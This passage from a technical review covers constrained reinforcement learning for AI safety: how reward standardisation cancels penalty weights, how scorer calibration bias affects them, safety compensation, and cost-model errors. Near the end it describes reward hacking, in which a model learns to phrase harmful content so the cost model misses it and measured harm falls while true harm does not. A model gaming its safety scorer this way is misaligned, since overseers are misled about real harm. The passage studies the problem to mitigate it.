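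Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this does not exactly preserve the original penalised objective. The standard deviation of the cost is 0.24 if one answer in a group of 16 violates a yes-or-no constraint and 0.5 if eight do, so dividing by it makes a unit of cost count about twice as much in the first group. For a given weight, a unit of cost therefore no longer offsets a fixed amount of reward, although dual ascent can still adjust the weight until the average cost meets the limit.

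The first test used a grid world with lava tiles and a battery that could run low, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. Ordinary standardisation drove both violation rates close to zero early in training, even though the learned weights were small. Separate standardisation let the rates rise towards 1%, as the limits allowed, and gave more consistent results across five seeds.

The second test trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan routes for a car. The target was 99% compliance with each of three rules. On real driving scenes, the results for two of the rules, with overall scores for real and synthetic scenes, were:

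| Method | Stays on drivable area | No at-fault collision | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, combined reward standardised | 88.7% | 95.5% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, standardised separately | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with dual ascent | 89.1% | 98.6% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Separate standardisation did better than ordinary standardisation on every measure in the table, but it missed the 99% target on both rules. PPO, which never had the cancellation problem, avoided more collisions.

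The third test used school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and correctness was one of the constraints. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of the problems with separate standardisation, 73.1% with ordinary standardisation and 89.1% with PPO. GRPO's advantage over PPO here was that it did not require training a critic. None of the three tests measured harmful answers.

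### A harm scorer with the wrong average

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters that answers questions about images. The model could give harmful help on at most 10% of dangerous prompts and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones, and each limit had its own weight. A separate model, the scorer, estimated the probability that an answer was harmful or a refusal.

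On a dangerous prompt, the reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of harm. Subtracting the penalty $\lambda p$ gives $1-(1+\lambda)p$, and ordinary standardisation cancels the factor $1+\lambda$. As expected, the harm weight rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. Han compared two remedies: the separate standardisation of Girgis and colleagues, and omitting the division by the standard deviation.

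A second fault remained. To compare answers, GRPO needs only a scorer that ranks them correctly. Dual ascent compares the scorer's average with the limit, so the average has to be right as well. If the scorer overstates the true rate by $b$, the weight stops changing when

$$\text{true rate}=\text{limit}-b.$$

Han's scorer gave an average refusal probability of 18% when the true rate was 2%, so $b$ was 0.16. With a limit of 10%, the weight could settle only at a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible, so it kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, against the pressure from the harm limit. If a scorer underestimates instead, the constraint can have no effect, because the measured value is within the limit from the start.

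The correction fits a rising curve to about 200 labelled answers for each question put to the scorer. The curve converts raw scores into realistic probabilities, which reduced the bias to about 0.01. Only the penalty and the weight update use the corrected scores. The basic reward uses the raw scores because the curve has flat steps, which would give the same score to some answers whose raw scores differ.

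The average rates of harmful answers over three seeds, on about 1,030 adversarial prompts kept out of training, were:

| Form of GRPO | No limits | Limits, raw scorer | Limits, corrected scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward standardised | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| No division | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Standardised separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Both repairs were needed to reduce the harm rate from 8.9% to 4.8%. Correcting the scorer did not help while standardisation cancelled the weight, and separate standardisation alone reduced the harm rate only to 7.6%. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests, with no training, gave a harm rate of 5.0%. But the instructed model refused 25% of harmless prompts chosen because they look risky, compared with 4% for the trained model.

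Han also distorted the scores of a better-calibrated scorer without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 made the averages too high, and both weights rose to their cap of 10. Cubing the probabilities made the averages too low, and the harm weight fell to zero. Harm was then 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scores. Each distortion had the same effect on the weights in all three seeds, which is good evidence that the average, not the ranking, controls the weight.

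The same language model supplied the labels for the correction and later judged the results, which could have made the method look better than it was. However, a correction based on another model's labels gave nearly the same harm rate without division, 6.6% instead of 6.1%.

### Fixing the weight at its final value

Using the better-calibrated scorer, Han ran a test that the robot studies left out, fixing the weight at the value where an adjusted weight had settled. Over 80 updates, the adjusted weight rose to 2.0 and then fell to 1.42, and the final harm rate was 7.6%. Fixing the weight at 1.42 from the start gave a harm rate of 12.0%, about the same as with no limit. Fixing it at 2 gave 8.1%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the adjusted run.

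This suggests that how the weight changes during training can matter, and that a strong penalty early in a short run may have lasting effects. But the adjusted weight averaged 1.60 over the run, so the fixed weight of 1.42 was also a weaker penalty overall. The comparison used only one seed, and results varied widely between seeds. The adjusted method reduced harm by 4.6 and 5.7 percentage points in two seeds and by only 0.2 in the third. Several more runs at a fixed weight of 1.60 would help separate the effect of changing the weight from the effect of its average.

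### Short runs and the starting weight

*SafeDojo* (2026) also uses separate standardisation, for robots controlled by models that take camera images and written instructions. It trains the model inside a learned video simulator, which predicts what the robot's camera would see after each action. One network scores progress on the task, and another predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, and the limit is 0.2.

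In simulated tests with obstacles near the target, the robot completed the task without a collision in 53.25% of attempts, compared with 45.00% with the best competing method. When the obstacles stood further along the robot's path, an arrangement it had not trained on, the success rates were almost equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%.

Adjusting the weight contributed little to this. On the single task used to examine the method's parts, the adjusted weight gave 48% safe success and a fixed weight gave 46%. The fixed weight also completed the task more often if collisions are ignored, in 68% of attempts instead of 60%. The starting weight made a much larger difference:

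| Starting weight | Safe success |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 26% |

The update rule helps explain why. After each update, the weight changes by 0.05 times the difference between the cost and 0.2. Since the cost cannot fall below zero, the weight can fall by at most 0.01 per update. A run that starts at 0.6 needs at least 40 updates to reach 0.2, and training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. In runs this short, the starting weight determines most of the schedule. A higher learning rate, like Han's of 0.5, would let the weight move further but would also make it react more to noisy cost estimates.

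### When safe answers offset harmful ones

All of these methods limit an average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that this is a poor way to make a language model safe, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones, a problem they call safety compensation.

Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the cost model assigns the answers costs of −10 and 5. Only the second answer is harmful. The average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, so dual ascent lowers the penalty weight even though half of the answers are harmful. Tightening the limit to −3, as Dai and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out, because costs of −11 and 5 average −3. The model can meet the limit by making a polite refusal safer while leaving the harmful answer unchanged.

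Rectified Policy Optimization replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so a safe answer has a cost of 0. If a safe answer is averaged with a harmful one that has a cost of 5, the result is 2.5, which violates a limit of 0. During training, the penalty applies only to harmful answers, and safe answers affect the policy only through their helpfulness.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on a model whose average cost already met the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average limit did not make the model safer, but training under the rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe answers. The same objection applies less strongly to Han's method, because a probability of harm can't be negative, so an extremely safe answer earns no extra credit. Even so, a 10% limit would allow a model to give harmful help every time on one kind of request if those requests made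 up less than 10% of the prompts.

Because the rectified cost can't be negative, the weight can only rise when the limit is 0. It stops rising only if the model never gives a harmful answer, which Peng and colleagues describe as extremely hard and perhaps impossible. In practice, the final weight would depend on the learning rate and the length of the run. A small positive limit would let the weight settle while still preventing safe answers from cancelling harmful ones.

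### Solving for the weight instead of scheduling it

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, question whether the weight needs a schedule at all. If the objective includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for any weight has a known formula:

$$\pi_\lambda(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y)-\lambda C(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

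Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$. A program can sample answers from the original model, score them, and use this formula to estimate the average cost at any weight without training anything. The average cost never rises as the weight increases, so a binary search can find the weight at which the cost equals the limit.

The two-action example shows how this works. Let the original policy choose each action half the time, with $\beta=0.1$ and a cost limit of 0.25. Searching between 0 and 2 gives:

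| Weight tried | Cost of the best policy | Next weight should be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | lower |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | higher |
| 0.75 | 0.182 | lower |
| 0.625 | 0.438 | higher |
| 0.688 | 0.294 | higher |
| 0.719 | 0.234 | lower |

The search converges to 0.71, the weight that dual ascent reached earlier with an entropy bonus of 0.1. Without the KL penalty, it would converge to 0.6, where the two actions tie.

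The method assumes that the reward and cost models are bounded and fixed, that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, and that the prompts used to choose the weight resemble those the model will receive later. It also needs enough samples. Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but one term grows as $e^{4(B_R+\Lambda B_C)/\beta}$, where $B_R$ and $B_C$ are the largest possible reward and cost and $\Lambda$ is the largest weight considered. If rewards and costs go up to 1, weights go up to 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, this factor is $e^{120}$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. In practice, rare answers can dominate the estimate. If the original model almost never gives a safe and helpful answer, the samples may contain none.

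Chittepu and colleagues use the weight to steer a model without changing its parameters. The model writes several complete answers, and their method picks the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the calculated weight was 0.6. In their tests, smaller weights led to costs above the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. For methods that steer each token as the model writes, the calculated weight is only a rule of thumb.

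This was the best of the methods they tested that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which trains the model, had the best combination of helpfulness and safety. When GPT-4o-mini judged the selected answers, changing the weight made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between the judge's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, which was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models in their main evaluation. Their explanation is plausible, but the weight might also have changed the measured cost more than it changed the actual harm.

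A developer could use the same calculation to choose the starting weight for a training run, although Chittepu and colleagues did not test this. It might help in cases similar to SafeDojo's, but it would not work for SafeDojo itself, which sets the KL penalty to zero. The developer would also need to convert the calculated weight for any version of GRPO that standardises rewards or costs, and recalculate it after retraining the cost model.

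### Errors in the cost model

Han's correction fixes an error in the average, but a cost model can also score individual answers incorrectly. If it gives a harmful answer a cost of zero, the penalty is zero at every weight. The correction doesn't help because it applies a rising curve to the scores, which never changes their order. A harmful answer that ranks below safe ones therefore never receives a larger penalty than they do.

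Such errors can go unnoticed even when the average is correct. Han had one person label 200 answers and compared those labels with the ones from the language model that served as judge. The person labelled 11.2% of answers harmful and the judge 9.9%, after adjustment for how the sample was chosen. But the judge missed 28% of the answers that the person considered harmful, and 19% of those it flagged were false alarms, so the two kinds of error largely cancelled out. This judge also supplied the labels for correcting the scorer.

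A safety measure can also miss some kinds of harm. SafeDojo's cost model distinguishes attempts with a collision from those without one quite reliably, but its labels record only whether contact occurred, so a light touch counts the same as a violent impact and a near miss counts as safe. SafeDojo's predicted cost was 0.10, within its limit of 0.2, but according to the paper, this does not establish that the robot meets the original safety constraint in use.

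Training can make these errors worse, because the language model learns whatever lowers the cost model's score. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful, the cost model detects seven in ten of them, and the limit is 5%. The measured rate is 7%, so the weight rises. If the language model then gives fewer of the harmful answers that the cost model can detect, the true rate falls to 8% by the time the measured rate reaches 5%. If it instead learns to phrase harmful content so that the cost model misses it, the measured rate also falls to 5%, but the true rate stays at 10%. Dual ascent adjusts the weight in the same way in both cases, and a higher weight increases the incentive for both changes.

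Dai and colleagues warn that continued training against the same reward and cost models can easily lead to this kind of reward hacking. They therefore compared versions of the model saved at different points in each run, partly by having people judge a small set of answers, and chose one that had trained enough but not too much. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, propose training against the worst case in a range of possible objectives, in case the one used in training is wrong. Their language-model experiment was a small convergence test on a 70-million-parameter model and did not examine a faulty cost model. The approach also requires the designer to include the relevant error in the range.

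The other remedy is new human data. In Safe RLHF, researchers searched for prompts that drew unsafe answers from the latest model, had annotators label the answers, and trained a new cost model on them. The first cost model correctly classified 96% of its test answers as safe or unsafe. The two later models classified about 85% correctly, probably because the new prompts produced harder cases. Each round of data took about three weeks to collect and check, and annotation cost about $70,000 in total.
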